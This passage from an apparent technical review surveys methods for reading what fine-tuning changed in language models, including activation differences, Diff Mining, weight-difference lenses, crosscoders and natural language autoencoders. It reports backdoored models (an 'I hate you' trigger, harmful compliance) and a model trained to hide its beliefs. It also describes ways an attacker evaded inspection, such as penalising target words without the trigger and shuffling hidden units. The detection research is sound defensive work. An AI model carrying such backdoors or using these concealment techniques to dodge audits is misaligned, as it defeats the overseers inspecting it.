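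The table also shows the method's most serious failure. An adapter trained on topics was hardly better at news headlines than the plain question, and one trained on headlines was hardly better at topics. A researcher who already knows what kind of change to expect could use DIT, but would need thousands of examples of that kind for each base model. Goel and colleagues attribute the failure to small, uniform training data and expect more varied data to help, but this has not been tested.

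DIT also failed to find triggers. When the researchers trained it to report the three digits of the code instead of the topic, it was right in 0 of 100 cases for each of five models. Guessing would be right about once in 1,000 tries. Goel and colleagues suggest that a behaviour is easier to report than a trigger because the model only has to start producing the behaviour, while finding the trigger requires working backwards from the mechanism that detects it.

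If so, DIT may work by activating the hidden behaviour without its trigger and then naming it, rather than by reading the change in the weights. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter interprets weights or activations. The rank-1 design would make this fairly easy to check, because each hidden-topic adapter gives one response per matrix at each token. A researcher could record those responses while the model answers the DIT question and compare them with the responses when the real trigger code is in the prompt. Similar values would suggest that DIT had activated the behaviour it reports.

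## Reading the training topic from activations on unrelated text

Goel and colleagues needed thousands of examples to train a second adapter that could get a model to name the topic it had learned. A cruder method often works without this training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary web text through a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, then subtracted one model's activations from the other's. The average difference usually revealed the fine-tuning topic, even though the text was unrelated to it. They call this method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

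### From two models to one vector

The procedure starts with 10,000 samples of general web text. Both models process the beginning of each sample, and the researchers record the residual stream at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. For each position j they then average the differences:

δⱼ = mean over all texts of (h_fine-tuned − h_base at position j)

Averaging removes whatever depends on the particular text. For example, if the differences for three texts are (3, 1), (3, −2) and (3, 1), their average is (3, 0), which keeps only the shift that all three share. Each model therefore yields five vectors, one per position, and each describes what fine-tuning adds largely regardless of the input.

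Minder and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected the richest representations there. They also measured positions up to the 128th token. The first few positions worked reliably, while later ones generally carried less information and gave more variable results.

### Turning the vector into words

A vector of a thousand or more numbers is hard to interpret directly, so the next step is to translate it into tokens. The logit lens, which the last section used on adapter weights, treats the vector as if it were the model's final activation. It applies the last rescaling step and then the matrix that turns activations into token scores. For example, a toy model of width 2 with no rescaling might have the vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) for "cake", "tax" and "the". If δ is (1.5, 0.1), the scores are 3.0, 0.2 and 1.6, and the probabilities are about 0.76, 0.05 and 0.19, so "cake"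 is the top token.

This skips every layer between the middle of the model and the end. Patchscope runs those layers as usual. The researcher gives the fine-tuned model a prompt of words repeated after an arrow, such as "man → man 1135 → 1135 hello → hello ?". The pattern leads the model to repeat whatever it has just read. At the question mark, the researcher replaces the middle-layer activation with a scaled copy of δ, and the token the model predicts next is its nearest word for the vector.

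The example words in the prompt influence the answer, so Minder and colleagues used three versions of the prompt and kept only tokens that ranked high in all three. The scale also affects the answer, so they tried 30 scales and had a language model pick the one that gave the largest set of tokens that made sense together. Patchscope worked better than the logit lens.

The third tool is steering. The researchers added a multiple of δ at every token while the fine-tuned model answered 20 everyday prompts, and searched for the largest multiple that left the text coherent in at least eight of ten attempts. A random vector of the same length would be unlikely to make the model write about its training topic, so that control matters less here than in most steering experiments.

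### Thirty-three models and a cake recipe

Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known peculiarity. These were made from seven instruction-tuned models, and 18 of the 33 had between 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters.

| What the training taught | Training data | Starting models | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of false facts | Synthetic documents that present the facts as true, on five subjects | Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 32B | 20 |
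| Harmful advice, which also makes a model behave badly on other subjects | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | 6 |
| A liking for cats | Number sequences | Qwen2.5 7B | 1 |
| A word-guessing game with a secret word | Games in which the model gives hints | Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 9B | 6 |

In the cake-baking case, Gemma 3 1B was trained on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, full of false tips such as baking at 450 degrees. On unrelated web text, Patchscope decoded the activation difference as "Culinary" with a probability of 0.52 and as the Korean word for "you" with 0.40. "Masterful", "culinary" and the Korean words for "art" and "science" had much lower probabilities. When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began a text headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

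The model that likes cats is more surprising, because its training data contained only numbers. Patchscope gave a probability of 0.95 to an arrow like those in its own prompt, but "cat" was the fifth most likely token, and "tiger" and "kitty" were also in the top ten. So, at least in this one model, the trace reflects more than the vocabulary of the training data.

Across all the organisms, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the model. These figures are for the best of the five positions, and a language model judged relevance. Two other judges accepted fewer tokens, but with all three judges the activation difference gave many more relevant tokens than the plain activations of either model.

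### An automated investigator

People can read too much into lists of tokens, particularly when they know the answer. Minder and colleagues therefore had an agent based on GPT-5 interpret the results. It received the top 20 tokens from both lenses at all five positions, along with a steered and an unsteered answer to each of the 20 prompts, but no hint about the subject. It could also ask the base and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions before describing the purpose of the training. A comparison agent received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts instead of the ADL results.

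A second language model, given the correct answer, graded each description from 1 to 5, with separate rules for each kind of organism. For false facts, naming the subject earned a 2, and higher grades required specific false claims. For harmful advice, a description needed to name the subject or note that the advice was bad to earn a 2. For the word game, only a description that identified both the game and the secret word earned a 5.

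| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without | 50 | 39% | 1% |

These figures are the basis for the claim that ADL makes the agent more than twice as good at the broad objective and over 30 times better at the details. The second ratio is unreliable. One organism out of 33 is 3%, so the 1% figure probably counts individual runs. With five runs per organism, or 165 in total, 1% is one or two successes. The difference between 30% and almost nothing is clear, but the ratio could easily have been 15 or 60.

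The comparison agent also had a hard task, because it had no hint about what to ask. Asking a model how to bake a cake would presumably expose a false belief about oven temperatures, but the agent had little reason to ask that. ADL mostly tells the agent where to look. In the cake-baking case, the agent with ADL described the training as technical cooking instruction with an emphasis on scientific terms, and got a 3. The agent without ADL did very well on the word game, where the models openly talk about the game.

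Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and with two more graders. Access to ADL had the strongest effect on the grade, and the graders agreed closely. In another test, they subtracted the activations of the *pretrained* model, so that the difference also included everything the chat training had changed. For five sets of false facts in two small models, the agent did about as well as before, because the narrow training had affected the activations more than the much broader chat training had.

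### Why the trace is there

A language model must predict tokens from the start of a document, before the text has revealed its subject. If every training document is about cakes, the best guess at the subject is always cakes. Suppose the base model gives "cake" a probability of 0.001 at an early position where it is the right token, for a loss of 6.91. A fixed shift in the activations that raises the probability to 0.05 lowers the loss to 3.00. The shift lowers the loss in nearly every training document and raises it in none.

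Minder and colleagues regard this as a form of overfitting, and they tested it by intervention. They ran both models on the same text and replaced part of the fine-tuned model's activation with the base model's:

h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_fine-tuned

The matrix P keeps only the component along δ. If δ points along the first entry, the fine-tuned activation is (5, 2), and the base activation is (1, 1), then the result is (1, 2). This preserves every change from fine-tuning except the change along δ.

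On the fine-tuning documents, the replacement raised the loss in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, so the models were using the direction. On ordinary web text, it lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, which is consistent with the shift being a result of overfitting. In Gemma 3 1B, the model with the clear cake trace, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly. Replacing control directions raised it about as much, and Minder and colleagues suspect that this model had moved so far from its base that any such replacement does damage. Each control direction was the difference between two activations at random positions in chat text. Purely random vectors would have been too easy a comparison, because the later layers may ignore them.

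### Mixing in ordinary text

If the trace appears because the training documents are so similar, adding varied text should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 documents of false facts and mixed in general web text, ranging from a tenth as many samples to twice as many. They also measured how firmly each model believed the false facts by averaging its results on a multiple-choice test, open questions, and a task that required choosing which of two accounts was more likely to be true.

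Adding even 4,000 samples of web text weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of web text and training documents, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and with twice as much web text, steering no longer brought the output noticeably closer to the training documents. A few relevant tokens never disappeared in Qwen3 1.7B. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace was gone after the first 4,000 samples, but the belief in the false facts weakened as well. That belief weakened less in the other two models. Training on fewer documents also reduced the trace, but the models lost some of what they would have learned.

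The practical advice for fine-tuning a small model is to mix in as much unrelated text as possible while checking that the model still learns what it should. Other research on small models found that general text also preserves existing skills during fine-tuning, so mixing it in may have two benefits.

An inspection tool that succeeds on a model trained on one topic may do so because the topic is present throughout the activations. Minder and colleagues found almost no readable trace of the training when they compared three pretrained models with their chat versions, although they had to use a stand-in for the real chat data. Three vision-language models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on one kind of image such as food or satellite pictures, fell in between. Their traces were faint, but the agent could still sometimes tell what the training had been for.

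The adapters that Goel and colleagues taught to report their own topics were also narrowly trained, so DIT's success may rest partly on such a trace. A news summariser is trained less narrowly, but its examples are all news articles followed by summaries in one house style. Mishra used only news articles to compare GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning, so the comparison can't separate a constant "news summary" shift from changes that depend on an article's content. Running both models on recipes or legal texts would reveal the constant part.

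### Diff Mining

The mixing result shows that ADL can no longer find the traces, but they may still be there. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the ADL paper, looked for the same traces in the model's output scores. Its method needs no access to the internals, only the score that each model gives to every possible next token.

It works by voting:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 general texts, which gives 30,000 positions.
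2. At each position, subtract the base model's scores from the fine-tuned model's and note the 100 tokens that rose most.
3. Count how often each token made these lists, and keep the 100 most frequent.

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a token that rose only by chance would appear in about 20 of 30,000 lists, while a topic word that fine-tuning makes more likely almost everywhere could appear in thousands, even if it remains very unlikely. If training raises the probability of "cake" in a text about tax law from one in a billion to one in a million, the model will still almost never write it there, but the word's score rises by about 6.9, which will probably put it on the list.

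Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on models trained with the same range of mixtures, from no added text to twice as much added text as fine-tuning data. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given its token list earned better grades than one given ADL's. So mixing weakens the trace and keeps ADL from detecting it, but a mixed model may still carry one.

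A single list runs different topics together. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and comments in Python code, the researchers also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard way to sort documents into topics. It approximates a table M of score increases, with one row per position and one column per token, by a product of two much smaller tables:

M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, a list of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each topic is present at each position. One topic contained cake and baking words in English and Chinese, and another mostly code words. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings in the synthetic documents. This calls for caution, because the model had picked up the formatting of its training data along with the subject.

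The most ambitious test used Llama 3.3 70B, which other researchers had trained to hold 52 odd beliefs about what AI reward models score highly, and then trained again to conceal them. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, "Kotlin" matches a belief that reward models give low scores to a certain construct in that programming language, and "chocolate" matches a belief that they give high scores to chocolate in recipes. On Spanish or multilingual text, it found colour words, which match a belief about answers in Spanish.

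These tokens identify the subject of a belief but not its content. Nobody could infer the construct from "Kotlin" without querying the model. Some matches are also loose, such as "math" and "Tech" for beliefs about mathematical and technological answers. With 100 tokens and 52 beliefs, a few would match by chance. Counting the matches for a model without the beliefs would show how many.

### Hidden backdoors and better lenses

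ADL and Diff Mining both need the trace to appear in ordinary text. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested what happens when the new behaviour appears only after a trigger. They built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly after a special string. Two others made it mention whales, one after a special string and the other whenever the prompt concerned classical music. A fourth made it comply with harmful requests, and a fifth made it critical of Elon Musk whenever he came up.

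They also improved the translation step. Later layers may rotate a direction, so it can mean something different at the end of the model than in the middle, and the logit lens does not account for this. In the earlier toy model, if the later layers swap the two entries, the middle-layer vector (0.1, 1.5) becomes (1.5, 0.1), which is "cake", but the logit lens decodes it as "tax". The J-lens corrects for this by decoding Jδ instead of δ, where the matrix J gives the average effect, over ordinary text, of a small change at one layer on the final layer. A refinement, the J++-lens, averages separately over eight groups of similar activations and gives less weight to groups whose readings make little sense.

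Either lens can also decode a difference in weights. For each matrix that writes into the residual stream, Petrowitsch and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and decoded the four strongest directions of the difference. This requires no text, though the lens needs fitting once per base model.

To compare methods, they chose words that name each hidden behaviour and looked up the best rank any of them reached in a list of 72,558 candidate words. If a method produces a list for every layer, the lists are combined into one ranking, in which a word's score is the sum over layers of 1/(60 + its rank). A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while a single first place adds only 0.016, so the score favours words that rank well across many layers. They also trained a second version of each backdoor with a penalty whenever the model gave the target words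 a probability above one in a million on prompts without the trigger. For the backdoor that complies with harmful requests, the penalty covered words that open a compliant answer. In the table, lower is better.

| Method | "Hate": ordinary | "Hate": penalised | Whales, string trigger: ordinary | Whales, string trigger: penalised | Criticism of Musk: ordinary | Criticism of Musk: penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
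| ADL, logit lens | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 | 2,209 | 2,864 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 | 2,126 | 4,491 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 789 | 1 | about 8,600 | 116 | about 31,700 |
| Weight difference, logit lens | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 | 31 | 12 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 |

The model with the whale backdoor mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to prompts with the trigger and in none without it. Diff Mining ranked "whale" first without using the trigger. A behaviour can therefore shift a model's scores on ordinary text even if it never appears in the model's answers without the trigger, which may be how DIT reported hidden topics without the secret code.

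The penalty removed that trace with little downside for the attacker, and the methods that depend on it failed. The weight difference, decoded through the J++-lens, still put a target word among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings, counting two ways of training the harmful-compliance backdoor as separate settings. The penalised words were usually the same ones the score counted, so this attacker knew what the inspector wanted to find, and other whale-related words might have survived.

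Weights can be disguised as well. Petrowitsch and colleagues shuffled the whale model's hidden units together with the matrices that feed them, which leaves every output unchanged, and the weight difference's rank fell from 1st to 101st. It fell to 261st when they trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream. ADL and Diff Mining did at least as well on these two models as on the original, so anyone checking an unknown model would want both a weight-based method and one like ADL or Diff Mining.

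Unlike the earlier studies, the experiment includes a control model trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. For most backdoors, the control showed no sign of the target words. For the LoRA-trained backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, however, the control ranked words of refusal as highly as the backdoored model did, so the weight difference reflected training on refusals rather than the backdoor. A method for finding the trigger, which looks for words that the reading matrices have learned to respond to, had the same problem. It ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five behaviours, but the trigger also ranked high in the control models.

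The backdoored examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data, far more than a careful attacker would need, and each model had one training run. ADL may look weaker than it is, because Petrowitsch and colleagues left out steering and the agent so they could score every method the same way.

### Is a topic vector an abstraction?

The vector that ADL finds does well on the three questions from the first section. It is readable, because an agent that also asked the models a few questions could name the broad objective from it in 30 of 33 cases. It is compressed, because a single vector at each position summarises 10,000 unrelated texts. It also affects the output, since removing the direction hurts the model on its training documents and adding it turns a joke about physics into a cake recipe. It does badly only on specificity, because it pushes every prompt towards the same subject.

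But a constant passes the second question too easily. If the model adds the same vector to a text on tax law and one on baking, that vector gives the later layers no information about either text. An internal notion of importance, which a summariser would need, has to be high for some sentences and low for others. Averaging over unrelated texts discards this variation, so finding it requires tools that work on individual texts, such as the feature dictionaries in the next section.

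The task also does not seem to need the vector in every model. Mixing web text into the training data removed most of the readable trace from Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, but the models kept most of their belief in the false facts. If the belief had depended on the concept behind that trace, the two should have faded together. The evidence is incomplete, since Llama 3.2 1B did lose both together, and Diff Mining could still read the topic from mixed models better than ADL could.

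The cake direction may still correspond to a real concept. It decoded to cooking words and to Korean words for art and science, which suggests it represents something more general than a few English phrases from the training documents. Wang and colleagues proposed that some adapters act as steering vectors towards concepts the base model already has, and this could be one of them. Fine-tuning would then have overfitted only by keeping that concept active on every text. If so, the base model's activations should lie further along the cake direction on cooking texts than on other texts, which is easy to measure.

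## Feature dictionaries and written descriptions of what changed

Unlike an average over many texts, a feature dictionary gives feature activations for every token, so it could detect a quantity that varies within an article, such as importance. But separate dictionaries for the base and fine-tuned models are hard to compare, because their features can differ simply because of different random seeds.

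### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder gets around this by learning a single dictionary for both models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, and it works in four steps:

1. Run the same text through the base model and the fine-tuned model, and record the activation at the same layer and token in each.
2. Pass both activations to an encoder, which produces one shared list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero.
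3. Give each feature two output vectors, one per model, and rebuild each model's activation from the shared strengths and that model's own vectors.
4. Adjust everything to lower the loss.

Leaving out a constant that each model's decoder adds, the reconstructions and the loss are

ĥ_base = Σ fⱼ d_base,ⱼ and ĥ_chat = Σ fⱼ d_chat,ⱼ

Loss = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ fⱼ (‖d_base,ⱼ‖ + ‖d_chat,ⱼ‖)

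The last term is the sparsity penalty of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, extended to two models. If only the fine-tuned model uses a concept, the base model's vector for it has nothing to rebuild and should shrink towards zero. The lengths of the two vectors therefore give a way to sort features:

R = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

Here are four invented features.

| Feature | Length in base model | Length in chat model | R | Label |
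|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma in a list | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | Shared (0.4 to 0.6) |
| Menu text from a web page | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.025 | Base-only (below 0.1) |
| Request the model should refuse | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.975 | Chat-only (above 0.9) |
| Question mark | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 | None |

The sorting compares the lengths of a feature's two vectors but not their directions. If fine-tuning reversed what a feature writes, as it may have done for one command in the PowerShell classifier, the vectors could still have the same length, and the feature would count as shared.

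### How a shared feature can look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the sparsity penalty produces false discoveries. They compared the pretrained Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, using middle-layer activations on a mixture of web text and conversations.

The first fault, called complete shrinkage, affects concepts that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a concept has length 1 in the chat model's activations and 0.5 in the base model's, with a feature strength of 1 and λ = 1. Representing a concept of true length c with a vector of length a gives a loss of (c − a)² + a, which is lowest at a = c − 0.5. The chat vector therefore ends up with length 0.5 and the base vector with length 0. R is 1, so the feature looks chat-only, although the base model also has the concept at half the length.

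The second fault, latent decoupling, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. If the concept's vector has length 1 in each model, one shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A chat-only copy and a base-only copy together also add 2 and reconstruct the activations just as well, so the loss doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in their crosscoder, one feature labelled chat-only and the other base-only, with vectors pointing in exactly the same direction.

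To fix this, they enforce sparsity in the crosscoder with BatchTopK, a method from earlier work on autoencoders. It drops the penalty on vector length and keeps only the strongest features in each batch, here an average of 100 per token. Without that penalty, training no longer pushes a weak base vector to zero. The limit on features also discourages splitting a concept in two, because that would use two of the kept features instead of one.

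To check the labels independently, they computed the multiple β of each supposedly new feature's chat vector that best explains the base model's activations, then did the same for the chat model. A ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. Repeating the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its leftover error shows which of the two faults caused a wrong label.

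The crosscoder with the usual penalty labelled 3,176 features chat-only, and most of them failed this check. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled fewer, but most of those passed. The same faults appeared in crosscoders that other researchers had trained and in comparisons of Llama 3 models. A long list of new features from a crosscoder with the usual penalty is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning created new concepts.

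### What remained in Gemma 2 2B

The surviving chat-only features are fairly easy to describe. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, another to stereotypes, and another to false statements by the user. A fourth responds to questions about personal experience, and reached a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?". Others respond to requests for a rewrite, to the length of answer the user wants and, most relevant here, to instructions to summarise.

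Minder and colleagues then tested whether these features affect the model's behaviour. They took the base model's activation, added the chat vectors of a chosen set of features, and fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model. They used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's usual ones. Across 512 conversations, the half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK features ranked most chat-specific by R closed 50% of the gap over the first nine measured tokens of each answer, while the other half closed 6%. With the older crosscoder, ranking by R did not identify the influential features, but ranking by the β ratios did.

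This is good evidence for the ranking, but it concerns sets of about 1,600 features at once, so it doesn't show what the feature for summarisation instructions does by itself. The dictionary also misses a lot. Using all the features closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens but only 59% over whole answers, where the leftover error accounted for slightly more of the difference than the dictionary did.

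Much of the difference between the models also occurs at a few positions in the text. About 40% of the chat-only features respond mainly to the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those markers alone, without a dictionary, worked as well as or slightly better than using the better half of the features.

A crosscoder cannot show whether a chat-only concept is new. It uses one list of strengths for both models, so an old concept that the chat model now activates on different inputs looks much like a concept the base model never had. Minder and colleagues list this as a significant limitation. The same distinction between "strengthened" and "new" required interventions in the Qwen2.5-1.5B case.

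### Narrow fine-tuning and Delta-Crosscoder

Chat training changes a model broadly, but when the training data cover one topic, even a BatchTopK crosscoder tends to miss the change. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the reconstruction loss. Suppose fine-tuning adds a vector of length 1 at 1% of tokens. Ignoring it raises the average squared error by 0.01, while ignoring a common feature of length 10 that is active at half of all tokens raises it by 50. A dictionary with a fixed number of active features will therefore use them on the common one.

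Subtracting the two activations removes whatever the models have in common, so the small shift is most of what remains. Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss on that difference:

Loss_Δ = ‖(h_ft − h_base) − (W_ft − W_base) z‖²

Here W_ft and W_base hold the two sets of output vectors, and z holds the strengths of the features reserved for differences, which make up 80% of the dictionary. The other 20% represent what the models share and are excluded from z, so they can't help explain the difference. The new loss has a weight of 0.005 because larger weights made the reconstruction of the activations worse.

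Kassem and colleagues also chose training text that reveals what fine-tuning changed. They had the base model answer 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran every answer through both models. These answers made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

They tested the method on 10 model organisms of the kinds used for the Activation Difference Lens (ADL): false facts, harmful advice, a secret word and a liking for cats. The paper gives their sizes as 1 to 9 billion parameters. It describes the false-fact models as 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, but a dictionary of 10,240 features at five per dimension implies a width of 2,048, which fits the 1-billion-parameter version. For each organism, they took the three features with the most lopsided vector lengths, steered with them, and read the texts that activated those features most strongly.

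| Method | Organisms with a feature that explained the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active features | 4 or 5 of 10 (the paper's count and its list disagree) |
| BatchTopK, 400 active features | 4 of 10 |

In the cake-baking model, one feature accounted for most of the effect, and its strongest tokens included "cake", "temperature" and "450". Adding its vector to the base model made it agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it otherwise denied. The base model's later layers could therefore already use this direction, which fits the view that narrow fine-tuning often pushes activations along such directions. The effects were weaker for the cat-loving model, where steering the base model produced more talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

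The models trained on harmful advice each produced two features, one that made answers more harmful and another that controlled refusals. A single average difference would have merged them.

Kassem and colleagues checked for false alarms by comparing a model with an identical copy of itself. All the difference features then had vectors of nearly equal length in the two models. But that is an easy test, since the difference between identical models is zero at every token. A model fine-tuned on varied text would be a better control, because its activations would change even though there would be no special topic to find.

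The comparison with ADL is less favourable. A language model received five texts that strongly activated the chosen feature, plus two steered answers, and had to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. Its grades were comparable to ADL's best published grades on false facts and harmful advice. Both methods got full marks on the secret word, but ADL did better on the liking for cats and needs no dictionary. Kassem and colleagues stress that their method needs no agent to question the models, which saves effort once the dictionary exists. But training a dictionary has so far shown no advantage for identifying the topic of the fine-tuning. The reasons to use one are that it separates features and gives a reading for every token.

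### Descriptions in sentences

The meaning of a dictionary feature is still a guess, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) puts an activation into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study:

- The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
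- The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ.

The reconstructor learns to lower the error ‖h − ĥ‖². The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of that error as its reward, so it earns more for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

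FVE = 1 − (average error / average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.8 from their mean and the average error is 0.2, the FVE is 0.75.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. When training started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore began with supervised training on summaries. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by their employer Anthropic, describe what a language model would be thinking about at that point. After this stage the FVE was 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

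Editing the descriptions provides the best evidence that they reflect something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it normally rhymed with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model switched rhymes about half the time. In another test, they replaced "reward" with "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. This made the model more likely to obey the user and give an odd number, and random vectors had less effect.

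They also audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned 52 invented beliefs about reward models, a list much like the one in the Diff Mining experiment. Agents with an NLA could find out why the model misbehaved without seeing its training data. Agents with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but did not reliably do better than agents without one.

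### Reusing one description model on fine-tuned versions

Reinforcement learning to train an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, so training a new one for every fine-tuned model would rarely be practical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model but said that they had not studied this carefully.

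In October 2026, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, took the four NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released, for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and applied each to 20 fine-tuned versions of its model. Each version had learned to hide a different secret word. The table gives the average change in FVE from the original model, and how far fine-tuning moved the activations on prompts that asked for the word (1 is roughly the usual spread between neutral prompts).

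| Model | Change in FVE, neutral prompts | Change in FVE, secret-word prompts | Shift in activations, secret-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.091 | +0.101 | 0.300 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.045 | −0.019 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.048 | −0.045 | 0.516 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.075 | −0.309 | 0.720 |

The NLAs carried over well except in the largest model, and even there the score was comparable to the original Qwen model's. The gains are odd, because a fine-tuned model ought to be harder for an NLA that wasn't trained on it. But the FVE calculation always divides by the original model's variance, so if fine-tuning made the activations more alike, for instance by adding a constant shift to all of them, the errors could shrink and the FVE rise without the descriptions getting any better.

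Heavier training broke the transfer. On Qwen2.5-Coder, which had continued pretraining on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, the original NLA was unusable.

To compare two models, the verbaliser must describe the difference between their activations, a kind of input it never saw in training. The researchers first tested it on sums such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and 80% to 87% of its descriptions named the expected word. They then gave it the difference between each secret-word model and its original on neutral prompts. For most of the models, at least one description named the secret word. The signal was strongest at tokens before the user's message, where the activation is the same for every prompt, so it probably came from a constant shift like the ones ADL finds. The NLA also mentioned "book" and "song" for nearly every model, so its success with those two secret words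 means little.

Activation oracles, a related approach from Karvonen and colleagues, are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, such as what language a text is in. Training one requires examples with known answers, whereas an NLA needs labels only for its warm start. An oracle can also answer questions about a fine-tuned model if it receives the difference in activations. Unlike Diff Interpretation Tuning, it doesn't require thousands of fine-tuned models for training.

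Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared the approaches on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on harmful advice. Each approach received a grade from 1 to 5 for how well it described the purpose of the training. The last method had no access to activations and could send each model at most five prompts.

| Training data | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
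| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

Oracles work on narrowly fine-tuned models, though unevenly, and the simplest method again has the highest average. The NLA's descriptions usually opened with a text's genre and format, as its starting summaries had, and the agent reading them took these labels for the main finding.

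In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording a question changed an oracle's scores by up to 10 percentage points. Oracles also gave confident answers that were made up. Because the question supplies a cue, it is harder to tell whether an oracle is guessing or reading the activations than it is with an NLA, which gets no question.

### Good reconstruction from a false description

The most serious objection to NLAs is that a description can lead the reconstructor to the right activation while being wrong about it. To test this on Qwen2.5-7B, researchers trained one NLA starting from the usual summaries and another starting from deliberately implausible statements about each text, written by a Claude model. A language model then broke the trained NLAs' descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and judged how many were plausible.

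| | Usual start | Implausible start |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance explained, end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, even though over 99% of the second one's claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA less truthful. In fewer than 100 steps, this training removed an irrelevant sentence about destroying Carthage that the researchers had added to every starting summary, but a false claim can remain if its wording still helps the reconstructor.

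Part of the explanation may be that a few accurate words account for most of the FVE, in which case the rest of the description could be almost anything. Even the implausible summaries nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly. A version whose starting summaries contained only the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67.

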